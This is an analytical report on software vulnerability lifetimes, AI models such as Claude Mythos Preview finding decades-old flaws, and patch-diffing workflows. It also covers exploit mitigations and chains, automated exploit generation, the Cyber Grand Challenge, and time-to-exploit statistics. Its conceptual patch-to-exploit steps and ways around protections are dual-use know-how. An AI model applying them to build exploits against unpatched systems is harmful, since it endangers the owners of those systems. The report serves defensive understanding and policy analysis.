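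Old flaws made up such a large share mainly because most of the code was old. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 1998. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* OpenBSD and Firefox both became more secure with time, but later developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

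Tracing flaws by hand is too slow for large samples. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, automated the process by starting from each repair and estimating when earlier changes had introduced the faulty code. Individual estimates may be wrong, but the errors largely cancel out in the average. They found that flaws lasted about four years on average, ranging from around two in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to around seven in OpenSSL. The average age of the flaws that developers fixed each year was rising as the code grew older.

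The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of being found in the next year hardly depends on how long it has survived. With an average lifetime of four years, half of flaws last less than 2.8 years, 1.4 per cent last more than 17 years, and about 0.12 per cent last more than 27. With OpenSSL's average of seven years, 9 per cent last more than 17 years and 2 per cent last more than 27. Like the OpenBSD figures, these cover only flaws that were eventually found, but they suggest that software with thousands of flaws contains some that are decades old.

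### The old flaws that AI models found in 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes several such flaws, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found by reading source code and running the programs. The OpenBSD flaw dates from 1998, when developers added a feature that lets a receiving computer report which parts of a transmission have arrived, so that the sender resends only the missing ones. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start.

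This was usually harmless. A second error crashed the machine if one report removed the only gap from the list and also added a new one, which could happen only if the start of the range was below one number and above a larger one. A start value very far from both numbers could pass both comparisons, because these position numbers wrap around after about 4.3 billion and OpenBSD's way of comparing them fails when they are very far apart. Anyone who could connect to the machine could therefore crash it. The flaw was in OpenBSD for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it is not among the 140 flaws they counted because nobody had reported it.

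The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, also arises because one number can mean two things. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but someone can construct a frame in which a real slice gets that number, and the program then writes outside its buffer. The marker dates from 2003, but only a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it dangerous, so the flaw is 23 or 16 years old depending on which date you count from. Fuzzers had missed it, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

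The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, is much simpler and much more dangerous. It lets a stranger take full control of a machine that runs FreeBSD's file-sharing service, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. The code copies data into a 128-byte buffer, and the sender controls how much is copied, which is essentially the textbook error from the previous section. The flaw presumably lasted 17 years because hardly anyone had read that part of the code with security in mind.

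The searches were fairly cheap. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Several groups then tested whether weaker models could find the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gave eight small or cheap models the faulty function alone, with some explanation of where its data came from. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared giving models the isolated function with giving them the whole file, making eight attempts with each of five models. David and Gervais's *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the right file and tools for searching it. Semgrep and Fort's employer, AISLE, both sell tools for finding flaws, so they have an interest in showing that the surrounding system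 matters more than the model.

| Test | Code the models saw | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Faulty function | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, three leading models | Faulty function | 24 of 24 attempts | 1 of 24 attempts |
| Semgrep, all five models | Whole file | 2 of 40 attempts | 0 of 40 attempts |
| David and Gervais | Whole file | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |

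The models could usually recognise the simple flaw when someone pointed them to the right few lines, but they seldom found it in a file of a thousand lines or more. They also raised false alarms often enough that a tool like this would overwhelm its users with them. When Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function, five reported a flaw in at least one of three runs.

David and Gervais tested six flaws in all, and only six of 54 attempts found the right one. Five of the successes came from GPT-5.5, at a total cost of about $61 for its 18 attempts. Three attempts per flaw is a small budget next to Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD, so the result does not show that these models could never find the rest. (The paper calls one of its models Claude Opus 4.7 but gives an identifier dated May 2025, which seems to belong to a much older model, so that model's single success is hard to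 interpret.)

A better search system can make up for some of a model's weakness. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models found the FreeBSD flaw while scanning code systematically, without anyone selecting the function for them. De Wachter and colleagues mention another repetition in which models running on a single consumer graphics card found the flaw, but also raised many false alarms until the tester added a step to check whether an attacker could reach the code. AISLE had also been using models other than Mythos to find flaws in OpenSSL since 2025, some of them more than 25 years old. So Mythos was probably not the only model that could have found the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw is better evidence of unusual ability, because no other model in these tests found it without being shown the function.

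### Does each repair leave fewer flaws?

In a 2014 talk, Geer said that repairing one flaw removes a sixth of the danger if a product has six flaws, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. He thought flaws were scarce enough that the US government should buy every one on the market, offering ten times any competing bid, and publish them all.

The security writer Bruce Schneier had raised the question in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014). He thought flaws were so plentiful that American agencies and China would mostly find different ones, and that patching the ones the agencies found would do little to hinder an attacker. But he added that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Schneier concluded that governments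 should disclose almost all the flaws they find, which is close to Geer's advice.

Rescorla took the most sceptical position earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), which looked for signs that products were running out of flaws. He tracked how many flaws people found over the years in four systems, including 111 in Windows NT 4.0 and 106 in Solaris 2.5.1, and saw no clear decline. When he grouped the flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. The samples were small and noisy, so a slow decline could easily have gone unnoticed, and the results do not prove that flaws are dense. Ozment and Schechter did find such a decline when they followed a single product for longer.

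The number of flaws found also depends partly on how much effort goes into finding them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A steady rate of discovery might therefore mean that many flaws remain, or that the number remaining is falling while more people search for them.

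Rescorla also worked out when disclosing a flaw pays off. Publishing it leads to attacks on machines that nobody has patched yet, at some cost C_pub. Keeping it secret costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. That adds a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

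If secret attacks do half as much harm as public ones, finding and disclosing a flaw reduces harm only if the chance that someone else would find it, p, is above two-thirds. Rescorla assumed that every undiscovered flaw is equally likely to be found next, which makes p small when there are many flaws. A critic on a mailing list replied that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question needed more study.

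In 2005, Ozment collected data on how often different people independently find the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one independent finder for just under 8 per cent of flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had a second finder within a year. RAND's study of secret exploits put the figure at 5.7 per cent a year. The samples differ a lot. People who hunt for bug bounties often search the same places with the same tools, whereas the owner of a secret exploit has reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find.

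These rates can change Rescorla's answer, because the chance of rediscovery grows over time. At 20 per cent a year, p passes two-thirds after about five years, but at 5.7 per cent it takes almost 19. Keeping a flaw secret for a few months could therefore do little harm on average, while keeping it secret for a decade would be unwise at the higher rate.

Rediscovery also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws are left. Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and counting how many appear in a second catch. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* applies the method to software. If one team finds 41 flaws, another finds 62, and six are the same, the estimated total is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. By the same reasoning, a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent a year means that there are about five times as many flaws as other people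 find in a year, and a rate of 5.7 per cent means about 18 times as many. Both are probably underestimates, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When some are easier, the two teams' findings overlap more and the estimate is too low.

A stock of flaws equal to five to 18 years of discoveries is large, but steady repair would noticeably reduce it if nobody added new ones. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) suggests that the two sides could be reconciled, because flaws may be sparse in a well-studied project such as OpenSSL, while there is so much software, changing so fast, that the world never runs out of them. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that any modern software people use always has more flaws to find.

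AI may soon provide a better test, because cheap models let people search for flaws far more thoroughly. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which strengthens the case for repairing each one. In a September 2026 post on Schneier on Security, Schneier predicted that the number of vulnerabilities found would keep rising as AI improves and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but he did not guess when the fall would begin.

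## How a patch is turned into an exploit

Someone looking for a new flaw may have to search millions of lines of code for a mistake that might not be there. An attacker who has a patch knows there is a mistake and can limit the search to the code that changed. Anyone who sees that the patch for the 64-byte server described earlier adds a length check knows what to send to servers that still run the old version.

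### What a repair reveals

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) explains why a patch can so often be turned into an exploit. Many flaws exist because a program accepts inputs it cannot handle safely, and developers usually fix them by adding a check that rejects those inputs. The position of the check shows where the flaw is, and its condition shows which inputs trigger it. An input that fails the check in the new version will therefore probably exploit the old one.

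In one example, a program takes a number from the user, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps around and starts again from zero. As a result, the program reserves two bytes or none for the three largest inputs. Someone trying numbers at random would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to hit one of them. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number, and a programmer who reads it can work out all three inputs in a minute or so.

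A patch reveals less about the flaw it fixes when developers enlarge a buffer instead of adding a check, or release the fix among hundreds of unrelated changes.

Defenders study patches too. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes how its author did so after the people who found the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm of 2003 refused to publish any details. He was working on a product that blocks attacks and could not write a rule for an attack he had never seen. He and his colleagues compared the old and new versions of Windows, built their own proof of concept and wrote the rule from that.

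### From the advisory to a crash

Getting from a patch to a dependable exploit takes roughly seven steps, although people often have to go back to an earlier one.

| Step | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the advisory | The maker's notice | The affected component and the type of flaw |
| Compare versions | The program before and after the patch | A list of changes |
| Identify the flaw | The changes | An explanation of the mistake |
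| Reach the flaw | The explanation | An input that triggers it, usually causing a crash |
| Gain control | The crash | Influence over what the program does next |
| Get past protections | That influence | The attacker's instructions running |
| Make it reliable | An exploit for one machine | An exploit for many installations |

Reading the advisory takes minutes and requires some knowledge of the product. In its notice for the WannaCry flaw, Microsoft named the file-sharing protocol and warned of remote code execution, which is enough to show an attacker where to look. An attacker learns little from a vague notice, and nothing if the maker fixed the flaw silently.

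Patch comparison, or diffing, means comparing the versions of a program before and after a patch. A tool lists the differences, and someone experienced with such code picks out the ones related to the flaw. Picking them out is harder when a release contains many changes. One of the Windows updates that Brumley and colleagues studied changed 21 functions and added five.

To identify the flaw, the analyst has to recognise the types of error described earlier. A new length check is easy to interpret, but a fix for a race condition may only move one line above another, so the analyst has to work out which two events could interfere with each other. A common mistake is to settle on a change unrelated to security.

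In Errata Security's experience, reaching the flawed code is the hardest part. The function may lie deep inside the program, and a message must pass every earlier check of its format, length and checksum to reach it. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of file formats or network protocols, and a lot of patience. Sometimes the attacker can't trigger the flaw because an earlier check blocks every dangerous value or the faulty feature is switched off by default.

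The Linux kernel is especially difficult. Most of its flaws appear only after a program makes several requests to the kernel, and many also depend on timing, as Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, explain. Fuzzers can aim at the lines a patch changed, but they work well only if someone has first described what valid requests to that part of the kernel look like. (Pu and colleagues' own system, which uses a language model, crashed the kernel for 56 of 100 known flaws.)

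### From a crash to control

In the 64-byte example, the attacker's message overwrites a return address, so the attacker gains control of the program almost at once. Many flaws are harder to exploit because the attacker may be able to change only a single byte, or may not be able to choose the value written. Attackers then try to arrange memory so that the flaw overwrites something useful, such as the stored length of another buffer. If the new length is much larger than the buffer's real length, the attacker can use that buffer to read and change much more memory.

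*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this progression into 16 capabilities and uses them to test AI models on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The lowest is running the code that the patch changed. The higher ones include, in ascending order, triggering the flaw, reading and writing within a confined region of memory, reading and writing anywhere in the process, and running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley criticise earlier tests for counting a crash as a success, because most of the difficult work comes afterwards.

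Writing an exploit requires close knowledge of how a particular program lays out its memory. Errata Security estimated that standard tools made this easy about half the time, and that the other half was very hard and often took several days. Many crashes can't be turned into exploits. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley 2018) describes running an automatic tool called Mayhem on 37,391 programs from the Linux distribution Debian. Mayhem found 13,875 bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command prompt, or fewer than two for every hundred bugs. It spent only about five minutes on each program, so a skilled person could presumably have exploited more of the bugs.

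Operating systems and browsers also contain protections that assume flaws exist and try to make them useless:

- Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as instructions. An attacker can no longer put instructions in a message and jump to them. They can still jump to instructions that are already part of the program and combine fragments of these to do what they want, but they need to know exactly where the fragments are.
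- Address randomisation hides those locations by changing them, typically each time a program starts. If there are 65,536 possible positions, a blind guess works once in 65,536 attempts, and most wrong guesses crash the program. However, a library usually moves as a single block. If the attacker learns one address in it, they can calculate all the others.
- A stack canary is a secret number stored in front of a return address. The program checks it before using the address and stops if an overflow has changed it.
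- A sandbox limits what a program may do even after an attacker controls it. Chrome processes web pages in a sandbox that cannot freely open files or start other programs, and V8 has a further sandbox inside that one.

One flaw is often not enough to get past all of these. An attacker may need one flaw to corrupt memory, another to leak an address, and a third to leave the sandbox. An exploit that combines several flaws is called a chain. In September 2026, criminals used a chain against people who clicked on a link in an email, according to Malwarebytes' *BlueMoon exploit kit turns Chrome and Windows flaws into attacks* (2026). The chain used two flaws in V8 and then one in Windows to escape from the browser and gain higher privileges. Fixing any one of the three would break the chain until the attackers found a substitute. A flaw that looks minor on its own can be the one an attacker needs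 to complete a chain.

Google's rewards give some idea of how much work remains after a patch is public. Lee and Brumley report that Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw against the version in current use, even if the flaw is already known.

The last step is to make the exploit work on machines other than the attacker's test machine, which mostly takes patient testing. Versions of the same product arrange memory differently, so an address that works on one may crash another. Errata Security notes that attackers usually adapt an exploit to the systems they care about and ignore the rest. Chaining several stages makes an exploit less reliable, since three stages that each work 90 per cent of the time all succeed only 73 per cent of the time.

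In 2008, Errata Security thought someone would probably have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch. This was a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement. RAND found that the median time to develop an exploit was 22 days. Errata's estimate may be so much shorter because it describes the fastest of many teams working on the most attractive flaws.

### Flaws that skip most of the steps

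Exploiting the flaw in the password-reset function described earlier takes almost none of this work. The patch would add a check of the visitor's identity, and an attacker who sees that check only has to send an ordinary request to a server that lacks it. The attacker doesn't have to turn a crash into control of the program or get past memory protections, and the same request will usually work on every unpatched installation.

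Command injection is often nearly as easy once the attacker knows which text the program inserts into a command. Attackers use both kinds of flaw heavily, so an average time from patch to exploit combines exploits that may take an hour to develop with others that take weeks.

### Source code and compiled software

*BinGo* (2023) points out that makers of closed-source software usually publish only a new compiled file to replace the old one. This file contains machine instructions without the programmers' comments and usually without their names for functions and variables. An analyst has to reverse-engineer it, working out from the instructions what the program does. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) lists the available clues, including constants, pieces of text, calls between functions, and the order in which instructions run.

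Comparing the files from before and after a patch is hard because adding one line can shift the addresses of everything after it, so a byte-by-byte comparison shows differences almost everywhere. Tools such as BinDiff instead match functions by their structure. They can still go wrong, because a compiler may copy a small repaired function into each place that uses it, leaving no separate function to match. *Locate, Then Reason* (2026) adds that two pieces of code can look very similar even though only one contains the fix.

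A software maker could scramble each update to hide the important change. Errata Security doubted that this would help for long, because attackers would write tools to undo the scrambling. It also expected scrambling to delay patches and make them more likely to contain errors.

With open-source software, anyone can read the change to the source code, often along with the developers' reason for making it. In Chrome, a fix becomes public as soon as developers add it to the shared source code, but users get it only in a later release. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023) tells Chrome's developers not to disguise security fixes, because attackers will see through the disguise.

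Researchers have repeatedly shown that this gap is long enough to build an exploit. Vumetric's *Mind the gap* (2020) reports that István Kurucsai and Vignesh Rao of the security company Exodus Intelligence spotted a V8 fix in the source code in February 2020 and had an exploit in three days, before the fix was officially released. In 2021, 18-year-old Rajvardhan Agarwal did much the same with another V8 fix, SecurityWeek reported. His exploit worked only if Chrome's sandbox was switched off or the attacker chained it with a way around the sandbox.

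Google responded by releasing fixes sooner. The gap fell from 35 days in Chrome 76 to an average of 18 in later versions, according to Google (2022), although The Record gives the reduction as 33 days to 15. Chrome later went from fortnightly to weekly security updates, which delivered fixes 3.5 days sooner on average, according to Computer Weekly. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits half an interval on average, so shortening the interval from 14 days to 7 should save 3.5 days. Linux fixes can take much longer to reach users. Pu and colleagues note that they often take dozens of days, and occasionally more than half a year, to get from the main kernel into the versions that distributions such as Ubuntu maintain.

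The maker of closed-source software can publish a patch and its explanation at the same time, so users and attackers learn of the flaw together. Attackers then need extra time to reverse engineer the patch, but this delay helps only users who install it quickly.

### Automatic exploit generation in 2008

Brumley and colleagues tried to automate the attacker's work. Their system took the compiled unpatched and patched versions of a Microsoft program and used an existing comparison tool to find checks the patch had added. It then expressed the conditions for reaching and failing a check as a set of equations. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy such equations, produced a candidate input. Finally, they ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether anything unsafe happened.

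It worked for all five programs they reported on. These are the times for the fastest successful method in each case:

| Repaired component | Comparing versions | Total time | Effect of the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library used by Internet Explorer | 372 seconds | 378 seconds | Crashed the browser |
| Web-server filter | 17 seconds | 28 seconds | Read protected files |
| Network component | 157 seconds | 186 seconds | Froze the machine |
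| Graphics component | 109 seconds | 119 seconds | Crashed the program |
| Image reader | 27 seconds | 131 seconds | Crashed the program |

"Exploit" here means any input that breaks a chosen safety rule, so a crash counts. In the three crash cases, the researchers eventually gained control by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be arranged as the exploit required. The web-server filter had a logic flaw instead, so the first input was already a complete attack. The filter was supposed to block requests for private folders, but it missed requests written with a different kind of slash.

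SANS Internet Storm Center's *The Patch Window is Gone* took the paper to mean that users no longer had time to install a patch safely. Errata Security replied that the paper's system automated only the quickest step, working out which inputs would trigger a flaw in a given function, and that this seldom took a person more than a couple of minutes.

Errata Security seems largely right. The researchers got Internet Explorer to the flawed function by recording it as it opened a harmless page that already used that function. They also made a suitable picture for the graphics component and supplied a sample message for the network component. The system then altered these inputs or worked out nearby routes through the code. People had done much of the work of reaching the flaw, and the times in the table don't include that work. The approach also needed a patch that added a check, and the analysis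 could quickly become too complicated. When the researchers included one more function in the analysis of the network flaw, the number of possible routes rose from 496 to 10,416 and the solver ran out of memory.

Their warning about distribution holds up better. They cited measurements showing that it took about a day for 80 per cent of the machines that checked Windows Update for a patch to do so. Whoever got the patch first could, in principle, attack machines that had not yet had a chance to download it. They suggested sending out encrypted patches and publishing a short key once most machines had a copy. But offline machines would still miss the key, and if attackers were already using the flaw, everyone else would wait longer for protection.

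### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a harder test in 2016. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems received compiled programs they had not seen before. Each had to find flaws, exploit them in its rivals' copies and patch its own, without human help. The final lasted just over nine hours and 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

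The systems exploited only a minority of the programs. *Re*, an email to a security mailing list (Stortz, 2017), quotes a tally by the researcher Chris Eagle in which the contestants proved flaws in 20 of 82 programs. Most of the flaws were simple overflows of the 64-byte kind. In Eagle's opinion, only one exploit corrupted the heap, the area of memory where programs keep longer-lived data and where many attacks on modern software take place.

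DARPA had also made the task much easier than attacking real software. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the programs were mostly small and ran on a special operating system that accepted seven kinds of request from them, compared with more than 300 on Linux. The paper, by the team whose system came third, compares the contestants to early self-driving cars that could cross a desert but would struggle in a city. *SoK* (2026) describes DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025 and used open-source software.

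Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs, more than any other contestant. It recognised four types of crash and tried a list of known techniques on each. A human expert would often use other features of the program to arrange its memory before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on finding a crash where the memory already happened to be arranged correctly.

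Winning the contest did not require much exploitation either. Mayhem broke down partway through and stopped finding new exploits, but it was far enough ahead to win anyway. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues calculated that a system that did nothing would have come third.

Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. It came last with 72,047 points, while the next team had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. Brumley calls Mayhem competitive, but the contest had the same format as DARPA's, in which doing nothing scored well, so the narrow gap to the next team is weak evidence of skill. Brumley also describes a case that is better evidence, in which Mayhem exploited a line of code that a human team had suspected but could not exploit. Mayhem could track a very complicated program state, but people were better at judging where to look.

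A human team used Mechanical Phish in the same contest. The system monitored how team members used each program and started its own search from their inputs. It found more than half of the team's flaws this way, including some it could not have found without human help. As with the recorded web page in 2008, the search worked much better when it started from input that a person had used to get deep into a program.

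## How soon known flaws are attacked

A skilled person can sometimes turn a patch into an exploit within a day, but attackers may already have been using the flaw for months, or may ignore it for years. Measurements of how soon flaws are exploited vary widely. Flashpoint, a company that sells information about security threats, reports that in 2018 an exploit existed, on average, half a day before the patch. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack came, on average, 63 days after the patch. The website Zero Day Clock, which counts from the flaw's publication rather than from the patch, had a median of 771 days for 2018. The three sources measure different intervals and include different flaws.

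### From discovery to a working exploit

Outsiders seldom learn when someone found a flaw, but RAND obtained records from a company that develops exploits, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The median time from finding a flaw to finishing the exploit was 22 days.

The developers already knew where the flaw was when the 22 days began, whereas someone who starts from a patch must first work out what it repaired. But the developers had little reason to hurry, because the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Since 22 days is less than one per cent of the average, a faster exploit would have gained its owner almost nothing. Speed matters more with an n-day, because many users can install the patch within 22 days.

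RAND did not name the company, so nobody can check how typical its flaws or its staff were. The median also leaves out any flaw that the developers failed to exploit.

Attacks on secret flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. Bilge and Dumitras searched for early traces of attacks and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used that early. The attacks had been going on for an average of 312 days when the flaw became public, so a negative time to exploit is not new. Disclosure then increased the number of attacks by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

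### From patch to first attack

Mandiant measures the mean number of days from a patch to the first known attack. The mean fell from 63 days for 2018–19 to 44 for 2020 to early 2021 and 32 for 2021–22, according to Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came before the patch on average.

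Mandiant's samples contained zero-days from the beginning, so the average did not turn negative as a result of Mandiant starting to include them. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) describes 60 flaws from Mandiant's data for 2018 and 2019. Attackers first used 42 per cent of them after the patch and the rest before it. Zero-days made up 62 per cent of the sample for 2021–22 and 70 per cent for 2023. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, calls the zero-day majority "consistent with past analyses".

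The growing share of zero-days explains part of the fall. Mandiant's figures also allow a rough check of whether attackers became quicker with n-days:

| Period | Average time from patch to first attack | Share of zero-days | Share of n-days with an attack within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 58% | 64% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 62% | 31% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% | 56% |

In the last column, the 2018–19 figure is 64 per cent because 27 per cent of all the flaws were first attacked within a month after the patch, out of the 42 per cent first attacked at any time after it. The 2021–22 figure is based on 29 of 93 n-days. The 2023 figure comes from CPO Magazine.

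These samples are small, but they show no steady acceleration. In both 2018–19 and 2023, 29 per cent of n-days were attacked within a week. Duo reports that Mandiant thought the time before n-days were attacked might have grown slightly in 2021–22. Two of the flaws from 2018 were first attacked within hours of the patch, so some attackers were already very quick then.

Late first attacks became rarer. Attackers first used 23 of the 93 n-days from 2021–22 more than six months after disclosure, but only two of the 41 from 2023. Because a few very late attacks can dominate a mean, this drop can have a large effect on the average. Mandiant probably saw fewer late attacks on the 2023 flaws partly because it had less time to observe them. It published the results for 2021–22 in autumn 2023, when the oldest of those flaws had been public for well over two years, and those for 2023 in October 2024,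 when the oldest had been public for less than two. A first attack in 2025 on a flaw from 2023 would have come too late to affect the average.

The choice of flaws also changed. The 60 flaws for 2018–19 included one with an identifier from 2010 and one from 2012, both with a first known attack in 2019. The later samples contained only flaws disclosed in the years they covered. A gap from 2010 to 2019 is roughly 3,000 days, which adds about 50 days to the average of a sample of 60. Metrick and colleagues do not state whether the 63-day average includes these two flaws. If it does, the change of sample could explain the entire fall from 63 days to 32.

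Some flaws have no patch, so there is no patch date from which to measure the time to exploitation. Mandiant had seven of these in 2021–22 and stopped counting at the end of the year concerned. Without this cutoff, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32. Seven flaws out of 246 could therefore move the average by 12 days, as much as it fell between 2023 and 2025.

When the time to attack is measured in days, it matters whether the count starts at the patch or at disclosure. In the 2018–19 data, makers released patches for 59 per cent of the flaws on the day of disclosure, but the average delay was nine days because a few makers took months.

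### What a negative average means

Suppose attackers start exploiting three flaws 40 days before their patches are released and seven others 7 days after. The mean is (3 × −40 + 7 × 7) / 10 = −7.1 days, almost exactly Mandiant's figure for 2025, but the median is +7 days. Owners who patched within six days would have avoided the attacks on seven of the ten flaws.

If the attackers who waited for the patch strike after one day instead of seven, the mean falls to −11.3 days. If they still take seven days, but an investigator discovers that one of the zero-day attacks began 100 days earlier than previously thought, the mean falls to −17.1 days. The mean is more sensitive to a single discovery about a past attack than to a large change in how quickly attackers use patches.

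In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the average time of −7 days from patch to exploitation to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before they are patched. That is true of the flaws Mandiant tracks, but it was just as true in 2018 and 2019, when more than half of them were zero-days even though the average was 63 days.

Attacks are often discovered late, so Mandiant expects to add to its research on past zero-days as investigators uncover old incidents. It uses the date of the first reported attack, and if a report gives only "mid-July", it assumes the latest plausible date. True attack dates are therefore earlier than the dates it records, and better detection would lower the average time to exploitation even if attackers changed nothing. According to SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* (2024), Mandiant attributed the larger share of zero-days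 in 2023 partly to better detection and partly to greater use.

Independent evidence indicates that attackers did use more zero-days in 2023. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reported that most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 began as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022 (Schneier on Security, *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, 2024). But the yearly number of zero-days has risen and fallen. Mandiant counted 81 in 2021 and 55 in 2022, and SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* gives 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024.

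Time to exploit also describes only the first attacker. A North Korean group began using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player in September 2017, about five months before the flaw was disclosed. A Russian group was using it within eight days of disclosure, and criminals were using it within about a month. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more did afterwards. The first attackers had no interest in most owners of the affected systems, so the time from disclosure to the later attacks mattered more to those owners.

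### From publication to a catalogue entry

*Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), by the security software vendor Rapid7, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean is still almost six times the median because a few flaws took far longer than the rest. The listing date depends on how quickly both CISA and attackers act, so the drop could reflect faster listing rather than faster attacks.

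Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or more that attackers used in 2025, up from seven in 2022. The 2022 count is hard to believe, since Mandiant found 55 exploited zero-days that year. Much of the increase probably comes from better records.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports a median of 120 days between a flaw's CVE publication and the first evidence of an attack, 24 times Rapid7's figure. It covers 884 flaws for which that evidence appeared in 2025, whereas CISA added only 245 flaws to its catalogue that year. VulnCheck includes old flaws if nobody had seen an attack on them before, and about a quarter of the 884 had been public for more than two years. Rapid7's sample must have contained very few flaws that old, because otherwise its mean would have been far above 28.5 days.

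The median fell to 80 days in the first half of 2026, as Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, concludes that attackers appear to be exploiting flaws faster. The full distribution, which includes figures from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), makes that less clear:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
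|---|---|---|
| Publication day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws with evidence of an attack within a month hardly changed, from 38 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, so an organisation that patches everything within a month would have seen almost no difference between the two years. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were very old.

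The top row of the table, which has attracted the most attention, rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to 29.0 in 2025, then fell to 23.4. The rise prompted the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). The headline does not mention that the figure is a share of the flaws attackers are known to have used, not of all flaws. VulnCheck's own report on 2025 described the timing of exploitation as highly consistent with 2024.

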